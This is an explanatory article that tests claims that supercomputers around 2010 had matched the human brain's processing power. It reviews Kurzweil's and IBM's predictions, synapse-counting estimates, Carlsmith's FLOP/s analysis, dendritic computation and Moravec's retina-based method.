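# Whether supercomputers in 2010 had surpassed the raw processing power of the human brain

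## What was claimed about 2010, and what do the terms mean?

Around 2010, several technologists and science writers claimed that the fastest supercomputers had matched the raw processing power of the human brain, or would within a few years. Raw processing power, or raw throughput, is the number of basic operations a system can do per second, ignoring memory, data movement and software. This is easy to determine for a supercomputer, because its builders know how many arithmetic units it contains and can time it on a standard problem. For the brain there are only estimates, and popular ones at the time ranged from 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second. Most of the disagreement about 2010 comes from these brain estimates.

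Alfred Zollar, general manager of IBM's Tivoli Software division, stated the claim plainly in a 2007 keynote address at a technology fair. Modha (2007), then an IBM researcher, quoted the forecast in a blog post, *Computers to rival humans, predicts IBM exec*. By 2010, supercomputers would execute one quadrillion (10^15) calculations per second, giving computing capacity that "operates at the same speed as the human brain". Los Alamos National Laboratory unveiled Roadrunner, an IBM supercomputer in that speed class, in 2008, according to the technology site TechRadar. Zollar gave no grounds for the brain figure in the quoted remark. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a long study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that Modha estimated in 2009 that a computer comparable to the brain would need 4×10^16 operations per second,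 forty times Zollar's figure.

The best-known prediction of this kind dates from the late 1990s, when the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that supercomputers would at least match the hardware capacity of the human brain by 2009. He put that capacity at 2×10^16 calculations per second (100 trillion connections, each performing 200 calculations a second). By 2005 he had halved the number. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) reproduces his remark to *Forbes* that about 10^16 calculations per second would be enough, at a time when IBM's Blue Gene/L ran at a hundredth of that speed. In an interview with Computerworld about his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he repeated the lower figure and added that Japan had just announced two supercomputers that would reach it by 2010. This remark is probably the source of the version naming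 2010, which the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap carries as an undated quotation from Kurzweil: "Supercomputers will achieve one human brain capacity by 2010".

### The grading of Kurzweil's prediction

Journalists checked Kurzweil's 20-petaflop/s prediction in 2009. io9's *Can Ray Kurzweil's Rosy Predictions Stand Up To Fact-Checking?* quotes the *Newsweek* article by Daniel Lyons that began the dispute. Lyons listed the prediction among those that were "wildly, laughably wrong", since the top supercomputer had only just passed one petaflop/s (10^15 floating-point operations per second). Kurzweil told *Newsweek* that he regarded all of Google as one giant supercomputer, and that it could perform 20 petaflop/s. He also maintained that he was off by a few years at most. A post at the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank, judged from his open letter to the magazine that the article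 was "something of a hack job".

Kurzweil (2010) defended the prediction more fully in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, a self-assessment of nearly 150 pages. Of his 147 predictions for 2009, he marked 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The supercomputer prediction is among the 12 he called "essentially correct". As evidence he cited Roadrunner, which sustained more than one petaflop/s, and Sequoia, a 20-petaflop/s machine that IBM was then building and expected to put into operation in 2012. He noted that Sequoia would be nearly eight times faster than China's Tianhe-1A, then the fastest computer in the world at about 2.5 petaflop/s.

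"Essentially correct" therefore means that the predicted event had not happened by the end of 2009 but looked likely to happen within a couple of years. Kurzweil justified the category by saying that the book gave its predictions by decade. He also compared the case with his bet against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) by 2029. If a machine passed in 2033, he argued, Kapor would win the bet, but Kurzweil's picture of the future would still have been right. That is a fair point about a trend, but it does not show that supercomputers had matched the brain's processing power by 2010. On that question the self-assessment is in effect evidence against the claim, since by Kurzweil's own 1999 figure the fastest machine of late 2010 had one eighth of the brain's processing power.

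Kurzweil judged a related prediction more loosely. He had also forecast that people would harvest idle computers on the internet to create virtual supercomputers "with human brain hardware capacity", and he marked this simply "correct". The largest such network, Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate protein folding, ran at 3.874 petaflop/s. Kurzweil called this almost a quarter of the brain's speed, but it is less than a fifth of his own figure of 20 petaflop/s. To make up the difference, he cited an analyst's guess that by 2008 Google had "perhaps 20 to 100 petaflops" across its servers. But those servers were handling many separate requests, so their combined speed is weak evidence of what a single machine could do with a single problem.

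IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* calls the scoring of his predictions difficult and contentious. One reason is that the percentage of successes depends on how the text is divided into predictions. The article reports a tally by Kurzweil that found 108 predictions in the same 1999 book, 89 of them entirely correct, whereas the October 2010 document found 147. Kurzweil did not claim that speed alone would make a machine think. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, quotes him as calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical".

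### Two answers from one magazine

By the autumn of 2011 the fastest computer was Fujitsu's K, in Japan. "The contraptions have won," wrote Fischetti in *Computers versus Brains*, a short text beside a graphic in the November 2011 issue of *Scientific American*. He wrote that the K computes four times faster than the brain and holds ten times as much data, though it draws enough electricity for 10,000 homes. The graphic reportedly rated the brain at 2.2 petaflop/s. That number appears in *Computers versus Brains*, a discussion that Hamlet53 (2011) opened on the MobileRead forum, where another reader asked how anyone could have measured it. The number is consistent with Fischetti's text, since TechRadar gave the K's speed in 2011 as 8.2 petaflop/s, about 3.7 times as fast.

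Fischetti (2011) made the opposite claim in *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*, an addition to the same graphic on the magazine's website. He wrote that supercomputers can store more than a brain and calculate a single equation faster, but that even the biggest "cannot match the overall processing power of the brain". He did not define or quantify overall processing power, but the rest of the piece describes an IBM simulation that used 147,456 processors and covered only 4.5 percent of the brain's neurons and synapses. (The piece gives the brain 20 billion neurons, a count that fits the cortex, its folded outer layer, better than the whole organ.) The online claim therefore seems to be about how much of a brain a computer can simulate, while the print text compares two rates of operation, so both claims can be true of the same machine at the same time.

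Other writers in 2011 also disagreed about the brain's processing rate. TechRadar reported that some pundits put it at 10 petaflop/s, which the K computer would soon exceed, but said this was too low. It gave the consensus as at least 100 petaflop/s, with some estimates as high as 1,000, but named no one who held that consensus. The only expert it cited on the point, the Microsoft machine-learning researcher Thore Graepel, doubted that people knew the brain's computational power and thought the two architectures were too different to compare easily. *New Hardware Needed For Future Computational Brain* (schliz, 2011), a post on the technology forum Slashdot, summarized a comparison by the Salk Institute neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that was based on power use and ability instead of operation counts. He observed that Tianhe-1A needed four megawatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts,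 and still had trouble with vision, motion and common sense.

### Neurons, synapses and FLOP/s

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. A typical neuron receives signals through branching extensions called dendrites and sends its own along a single long fibre called the axon. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms inside the cell different from those outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane. If incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon.

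The axon ends in many terminals, each of which meets another cell at a junction called a synapse. When a spike arrives, calcium flows into the terminal and can trigger the release of chemicals that cross the gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Modellers commonly represent the strength of this effect with one number, the synaptic weight, which changes over time depending partly on the past activity of the two cells.

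The number of synapses is much less certain than the number of neurons. Kurzweil assumed about a thousand per neuron and others ten thousand, which gives totals between 10^14 and 10^15. Firing rates are less certain still. In Carlsmith's survey of estimates, one author puts the average in the cortex at 5 to 10 spikes per second, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used 100 for the whole brain, and Kurzweil allowed 200 calculations per second at every connection. Carlsmith thinks many of these rates are too high. Most estimates of the brain's power multiply the number of synapses by the firing rate to count synaptic events, each of which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. But neurons also exchange current directly through electrical synapses and release substances that diffuse widely and affect whole groups of cells, and some non-neuronal cells may take part in the brain's work too. Anyone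 who counts only synaptic events assumes that these other processes matter little or would take little computation to imitate.

Supercomputers are rated in a different unit, floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), because scientific computing consists largely of these operations. A floating-point number is stored as a set of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so that very large and very small quantities take up the same space. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaflop/s is 10^18.

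A brain has no such rating, because nothing in it adds or multiplies stored decimal numbers in steps that one could count. The only literal test would be to have a person do arithmetic on long numbers with a pencil, and a pocket calculator is much faster at that. When a magazine gives the brain 2.2 petaflop/s, the figure must be an estimate of what a computer would need to do something that the brain does. Carlsmith says explicitly that his own estimates do not require the brain to perform anything like a FLOP, only that enough FLOPs, arranged by the right software, could do the same tasks.

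Popular statements of the claim tend to obscure this step by using the word "calculation". In Kurzweil's 1999 figure, a calculation is one connection in the brain acting once. His 2010 self-assessment restates the same 20 million billion calculations per second as 20 petaflop/s, which assumes that imitating one action of a synapse takes exactly one FLOP. It might take more, and Kurzweil allowed a thousand calculations per synaptic event for an upper bound in his 2005 book.

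### What "equivalent to the brain" can mean

Even if everyone agreed on how much computation to count for each synapse, it would be unclear what the total represented. Carlsmith illustrates this with an analogy in which a town wants to know whether it has enough bricks to build a bridge over its river. The only bridge anyone knows of is an old steel one. The builders can study it, work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, and may become confident that, say, 100,000 are enough. They still won't know the minimum number needed, because the old bridge is only one design and may use more material than necessary. Nor can anyone say how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to until the person asking explains what they want to know.

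Measuring the brain in FLOP/s is like measuring a steel bridge in bricks, because the brain isn't built from floating-point operations. Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" into four groups.

- **Doing the brain's tasks, by any method.** A task here is a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and producing working code within an hour. Consciousness and personal identity do not enter into it. The trouble is that studying a brain shows at best what is enough and leaves the minimum open. (Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected an exception for at least some tasks, ones that take up most of the brain's resources and that it performs about as efficiently as possible.)
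- **Doing the tasks in the brain's way.** This calls for a rule about how close the resemblance must be, and any particular rule looks arbitrary. A model that copies the spikes of whole neurons is far cheaper than one that follows single molecules.
- **Doing the tasks with software that people could actually find.** A very economical program might exist and yet lie beyond any feasible search. Finding software also has a computing cost of its own. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one picture, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as many.
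- **Resembling an engineered computer in some looser respect**, as when people speak of the brain's "hardware capacity" as if it came with a specification sheet. Carlsmith suspects that such analogies either turn into one of the other meanings when pressed or raise fresh questions of their own.

Carlsmith's own question is more modest than any of these. He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software and enough memory. He does not claim that this number is the minimum or the brain's one true equivalent.

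The statements from around 2010 shift between these meanings. Zollar's "same speed" and Kurzweil's "hardware capacity" are analogies with engineered computers, while Sejnowski's complaint about vision and common sense concerns tasks. Kurzweil's remarks of 2005 are harder to classify. He told *Forbes* that 10^16 calculations per second would provide a "functional equivalent" of all the brain's regions, and told Computerworld that the same number would "emulate" them. A functional equivalent only has to produce the right outputs, so it might need much less computing power than an emulation, which also has to reproduce the brain's internal processes. Carlsmith finds some support for reading Kurzweil in the task sense. A simulated mind in the strict sense, a whole brain emulation, simulates a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain does. It has to work the way the brain works,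 and the FLOP/s it needs depend on how much of the machinery inside each cell it must include.

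## How many operations per second would it take to model the brain's cells?

Most estimates of the brain's computing power leave out nearly all the machinery inside each cell and count only the signals that pass between cells. They multiply three quantities:

operations per second = number of synapses × average firing rate × operations per synaptic event

The first two give the number of synaptic events per second. The third turns that number into a computing requirement, and it depends on what the author thinks a synapse does.

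### Versions of the synapse count

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, signals arriving 100 times a second, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5×10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together before their signal stands out from the noise, and a computer would not need to copy that redundancy.

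Carlsmith lists eight other estimates of the same kind. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by about 10 impulses a second and got 10^16. The list also includes Kurzweil's 1999 figure of 2×10^16. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark assumed 10^11 neurons, each with 10^4 connections and firing once per second, and got 10^15 FLOP/s, though he warned of "many poorly understood complications".

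These estimates use different definitions of an operation. Bostrom counted each bit of a signal as one operation. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, counted 64 bits as one operation in 1996, which is one reason his total is only about 10^12. At least one of the calculations also looks wrong. The chip designer Carver Mead wrote in 1990 that 10^16 synapses each receive about ten pulses a second, and concluded that the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, but the product is 10^17.

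Carlsmith puts the range of all nine estimates at about 10^12 to 10^17, and attributes most of the spread to different synapse counts and firing rates. Several of the estimates are close to 10^16, but this agreement is weak support for any of them. They were all calculated with the same method, so they are all wrong if counting synaptic events is the wrong way to measure a brain.

### How often neurons fire

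Bostrom's figure of 100 signals a second is the input that fits the measurements worst. Recordings from living brains suggest that neurons usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second, and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to assume an average of 1 to 10. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second. In slices of human cortex, researchers drove one type of cell to an average of 338 spikes a second.

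The brain's energy supply implies an even lower average firing rate. The pumps that restore a neuron's voltage after each spike run on a fuel molecule called ATP. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that one spike in the cortex uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules in all, and that the cortex uses 3.4×10^21 of them a minute. About 13 percent of this goes to spiking. Divided among some 20 billion cortical neurons, that is enough for each to fire once every six or seven seconds, which agrees with Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes a second.

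Lennie repeated the calculation with assumptions that all tended to underestimate the energy a spike uses, and still got an average of only 0.94 spikes per second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. On these figures, Bostrom's rate is physically impossible as an average for the cortex.

Recordings often show higher rates, which may be partly because an electrode finds a neuron by its spikes, so researchers tend to miss the quiet ones. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. AI Impacts weighed several kinds of evidence and estimated 0.1 to 2 spikes a second for the human brain. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because of the energy argument. He still thinks 10 is possible, though Lennie would then have to be wrong by a factor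 of 10 to 100. The energy argument also has a gap, because Lennie's numbers describe the cortex, while about 80 percent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head.

With 0.1 to 1 spikes a second instead of 100, Bostrom's estimate falls by a factor of 100 to 1,000, to between 2.5×10^14 and 2.5×10^15 operations per second (5×10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 × 5). If each operation counts as one FLOP, the higher figure matches the speed of Tianhe-1A, the fastest computer of late 2010. The same correction brings the other estimates closer together.

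| Estimate | Synapses | Rate used (per second) | Operations per event | Total | Total at 0.1 to 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Bostrom | 5×10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5×10^17 | 2.5×10^14 to 2.5×10^15 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2×10^16 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Tegmark | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

Bostrom could reply that his figure of 100 signals a second represents a time resolution. In an endnote, he equates it with a simulation that advances in 10-millisecond steps and adds that 1-millisecond steps would raise the total tenfold. A program that updates every synapse at every step does the same amount of work no matter how rarely the neurons fire. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 1,000 steps a second, it makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second.

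Carlsmith thinks most of those updates can be skipped, because a synapse that has received no spike has nothing to pass on. IBM's brain simulations already skipped them, updating neurons at regular time steps but synapses only when a spike arrived. The lower totals in the table therefore apply only to software that skips idle synapses. Carlsmith says his own estimate could rise by a few orders of magnitude if idle synapses must be updated too.

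### Carlsmith's estimate, step by step

Carlsmith starts from 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. He then separately estimates the operations per second needed to model each of three processes: the effect of a spike on the receiving neuron, the "firing decision" (whatever determines whether the neuron spikes), and learning.

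In the simplest model, a synaptic event takes one FLOP, to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The computer doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition can also be less precise than a standard 32-bit FLOP. One study found at least 4.7 bits of information in the strength of a synapse, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough.

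Real synapses don't transmit every spike. The chance that a spike releases any transmitter can be below 10 percent at one release site and above 90 percent at another. Carlsmith expects that imitating this randomness would take little computation, although Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, told him it was an open question whether the brain uses it in some complicated way. The channels that open after a spike also take time to close, so the effect on the voltage rises and fades gradually. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per spike for this in 2010. Carlsmith sets his upper figure at 100 FLOPs per event, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for the unknown. The range for synaptic transmission is then 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

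Firing decisions might seem too few to matter, because the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. But a synapse needs a calculation only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less, whereas most models recalculate the state of each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second. The two effects roughly cancel, and the cost depends on which model of the neuron one chooses:

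- The units in many artificial neural networks add up their inputs and replace any negative total with zero. One such operation every 10 milliseconds, for 10^11 neurons, comes to 10^13 FLOP/s.
- A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns that real neurons show, takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, uses a set of equations to follow the currents through different kinds of channel. It takes 120 FLOPs for every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s.

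Carlsmith's best guess is that the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more than enough for the brain's tasks, so he makes 10^17 the top of this range too. Part of his evidence comes from attempts to predict when real neurons will spike. When experimenters injected a fluctuating current into the cell bodies of pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex, simplified models predicted 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes. This is a lenient test because the injected current bypasses the dendrites.

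More evidence comes from a circuit of about 30 neurons that drives rhythmic muscle movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Hodgkin-Huxley-type models reproduce the rhythms well. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell part of the circuit and found that very different settings could produce very similar activity, so a model may not need to get every biological value right. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, pointed out that most models still cannot reproduce its smooth changes from one mode of operation to another.

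The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because neuroscientists disagree on how the brain learns. The classic proposals, Hebbian rules, strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two cells it joins and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. In a more elaborate model, each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning does not erase old memories. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that this model takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a simple synapse.

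Researchers have long disputed whether the brain could use anything like gradient descent, since each synapse would need information about how much it contributed to an error. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (Wilmes, Pfister and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which the separate compartments of a neuron's dendrites supply that information locally. The review makes gradient descent a more reasonable guide to how much computation learning requires than it was in 2020, though it compares models and does not show that living brains learn this way.

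Some changes in the brain are also too slow to require much computation. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, disappear and form over two weeks. Carlsmith allows between less than 1 and 100 FLOPs per synaptic event for learning, which is within his existing range. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that learning might require more, because the brain may adjust its ion channels as it learns, and these far outnumber its synapses.

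Carlsmith adds no operations for the brain's other kinds of signal, most of which are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. For example, a nerve terminal may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of neuropeptide, a substance that diffuses widely. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. The case for leaving out electrical synapses is weaker. A model may have to update them at every time step, so they could account for most of the operations unless they are about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because of his impression that neuroscientists treat them as minor.

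The overall estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith says the matching ranges for synapses, firing and learning are not independent. He started from one FLOP per synaptic event and then observed that a hundredfold margin would cover most of the complications he had come across.

### Computation in the dendrites

The estimates so far mostly treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs. Carlsmith considers dendrites probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require, because they can do more than pass signals along. They contain voltage-sensitive channels, and inputs arriving close together can trigger a spike within a single branch. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five times as many spikes as cell bodies during sleep and ten times as many during exploration.

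Such branches can carry out small logical operations. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes a dendrite in which one input triggers a spike, but several inputs at once push the voltage so high that the channels shut down and prevent a spike. This resembles the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A unit that only adds its inputs and compares the total with a threshold cannot compute XOR, so a network of such units needs an extra layer.

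In his 2005 book, Kurzweil allowed a thousand calculations per synaptic event to capture how inputs interact within a dendrite. At 10^16 events per second, this gives 10^19 calculations per second, his upper bound for simulating a particular person's personality. That is 500 times his 1999 figure for the brain's capacity.

The best-known attempt to measure a neuron's complexity is by Beniaguev and colleagues, and Carlsmith discusses the 2020 version of their paper at length. They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond, from random inputs at its synapses. A good match required a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the currents through NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The larger network was therefore needed to capture what NMDA receptors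 do in the dendrites, rather than the general detail of the neuron model.

Carlsmith calculates that the large network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps for each millisecond of activity, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, this comes to 2×10^21 FLOP/s, about 20,000 times the top of his own range.

That number is the computation used to imitate a model of a neuron, not the computing power of a real one. Beniaguev and colleagues called their network an upper bound, since a smaller one might do as well, and the accuracy of the model it imitated is uncertain. They also required exact spike times, which the brain may not need. Predicting a thing can also take far more computation than the thing performs. A supercomputer can forecast a hurricane, to use Carlsmith's example, but that does not show that the hurricane could do the supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues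 proposed a better test, which is to train a living neuron on a task that requires a large network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn this.

Other studies modelled neurons with much less computation. In 2003 a two-layer network explained 94 percent of the variation in the output of another detailed neuron model, compared with 82 percent for a single layer. A 2018 study of a different cell reached more than 90 percent accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying a single nonlinear step, meaning one whose output is not proportional to its input. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies predicted different things. But they suggest that a small model captures most of a neuron's behaviour and that much of the computation goes into reproducing the rest exactly.

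Carlsmith credits Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, with an argument that the shape of dendrites limits how much computation they add. Because dendrites branch like a tree, each input feeds into only one branch, and the number of nonlinear steps cannot exceed the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes 1 FLOP and a nonlinear step takes 10. A point neuron, which adds up all its inputs and then applies one nonlinear step, needs 1,010 FLOPs per update. If ten branches each process 100 of the inputs before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120. Even with one nonlinear step per input, the total is only about eleven times that of a point neuron.

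The argument is much weaker if the computer skips idle synapses. A neuron with 1,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives only about one spike per millisecond. Processing those spikes then takes about one FLOP per one-millisecond step, whereas recalculating 100 branches at every step, at 10 FLOPs each, would take about 1,000. Skipping idle synapses lowered Bostrom's figure, but it also means that any constant activity in the dendrites would make up a relatively large share of the computation.

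Later papers keep the main finding about NMDA receptors but give different sizes for the network. The 2025 review mentions five to eight hidden layers, and *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) gives five. The 2026 paper adds that modellers still get useful results from large populations of neurons treated as simple on-off units.

Having more neurons may partly make up for having simpler ones, and vice versa. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) examines this with artificial networks in which the number of neurons and the complexity of each can vary separately. Increasing either should improve performance, but when the total number of adjustable values is fixed, a network with more complex neurons must have fewer of them. If the same trade-off applies to brains, a computer could perform the brain's tasks with simpler units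 than the brain has, as long as it had more of them. A whole brain emulation would have less freedom to do this, because it has to work the way a particular brain works.

### Carlsmith's verdict and the experts who disagreed

Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He sees less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed, partly because of separate arguments based on the brain's energy use.

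He also gives probabilities for a narrower case, a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the part it plays in the brain. He thinks there is about a 15 percent chance that such a model needs less than 10^13 FLOP/s, 30 percent that it needs between 10^13 and 10^15, 30 percent for 10^15 to 10^17, 20 percent for 10^17 to 10^21, and 5 percent for anything higher. So 10^15 FLOP/s has about a 45 percent chance of being enough. He gives it better odds in his general estimate because software that only has to perform the tasks can leave out individual neurons.

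Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, who disagreed about how detailed a model needs to be. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, thought very simple spiking models, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate a roundworm, doubted that such simple models would be enough, and recommended planning for the most demanding case until someone shows what can be left out. Eric Jonas said that accounting for activity in the dendrites could conceivably multiply the computation a simple neuron model needs by anything from 10 to 100,000. De Schutter said many common simplifications lack a solid scientific basis and are closer to habit.

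Carlsmith acknowledges that the way he found his experts probably favoured low estimates. Several of them also told him that opinions on this subject, sometimes including their own, are based partly on gut feeling or on the tradition a person trained in. The disagreement is largely about who bears the burden of proof. Some neuroscientists start from a simple model and ask for evidence that it misses something important, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and want evidence that a simplification is safe. Researchers cannot yet settle the matter by experiment, because they cannot record all of a neuron's inputs in a living brain and seldom know what task the neuron is helping to perform.

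In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith says that the arguments for numbers below his range are more compelling than the arguments for numbers above it. One argument for lower numbers comes from applying his method to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 graphics processor has about 2×10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it performs 2×10^19 FLOP/s. Its real speed is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high. Counting synaptic events could exaggerate the brain's power in the same way.

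Brain recordings offer some support for this. In networks of several thousand neighbouring neurons, activity tends to vary along only about ten independent dimensions, which suggests that much of it is redundant. But the comparison with a chip is limited, because engineers know that a V100's transistors exist to carry out arithmetic, while nobody knows the corresponding level of description for a brain.

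### How the requirement grows with detail

An emulation of a particular brain may have to include much of what Carlsmith leaves out, which would require far more computation. In a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which Carlsmith summarises, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation required at several levels of detail. A model that represents neurons or groups of neurons by their average activity requires 10^15 FLOP/s, and a spiking network requires 10^18. Tracking the metabolome, the small molecules involved in the cells' chemistry, raises the figure to 10^25, and tracking the states of protein complexes raises it to 10^27. Simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43.

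Carlsmith noticed that the roadmap's figure of 10^18 for a spiking network does not fit the method used elsewhere in its table. Multiplying 10^15 entities by 10 FLOPs each and 1,000 time steps a second gives 10^19 FLOPs a second. He describes all the figures as very rough, so a factor of ten may not matter much by itself, but it matters more to anyone who uses 10^18 as a precise threshold that a supercomputer has or hasn't crossed.

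The inputs also help to explain why the roadmap's estimate for a spiking network is so much higher than Carlsmith's. He estimated about 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 Izhikevich neurons, and a similar amount for their synapses if each event takes one FLOP. Sandberg and Bostrom updated all 10^15 entities a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived. Much of the gap between 10^15 and 10^18 therefore comes from how updates were counted and has little to do with how complicated a synapse is.

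Estimates from people who build brain simulations also depend on the level of detail. IBM's researchers inferred from their simulations that running a human-scale model in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated about 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation, according to a 2012 report. In 2018, he estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take 4×10^29 FLOP/s.

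No one knows which level of detail would be enough to preserve a mind. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation, participants placed it somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. Although they were a self-selected group with an interest in the idea, their answer still spans a factor of ten million, from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

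## What do the retina and the brain's energy use imply about its computing power?

Counting synapses gives an answer only after someone has decided how much of a cell's machinery matters. Another way of estimating the brain's power avoids that decision by starting from a job. One picks a part of the brain whose job software can already do, measures how much computation the software uses, and scales up:

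operations per second for the brain = cost of the software ÷ fraction of the brain that does the same job

Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It estimates the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks by any means, so it is a poor guide to how much a whole brain emulation would need.

### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers can study it easily in living animals, and its job is simple compared with the rest of the brain's. That job also resembles one that roboticists had learned to program. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes a retina of about 100 million neurons that sends its output along a million nerve fibres. Each fibre comes from one ganglion cell and reports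 on one small patch of the image. It signals either differences in light across the patch, which mark an edge, or changes in light over time, which mark motion. The retina appears to process about ten images a second.

Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or motion in comparable video. Moravec therefore calculated:

10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

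The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain's computing power at 10^14 instructions per second. An instruction is any single step of a program, such as comparing two numbers or moving one, and is not quite the same as a FLOP. Treating the two as roughly equal puts his estimate at a tenth of a petaflop/s.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running 3×10^12 instructions per second. That is about one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. The check is weak because nobody has measured that efficiency. If the brain's true figure were 10^16, Kasparov's efficiency would be about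 1 in 3,000, which is also plausible because the brain did not evolve to play chess.

Moravec's total works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

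### The choice of scaling rule

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina to the brain by number of neurons and arrived at 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the total tenfold.

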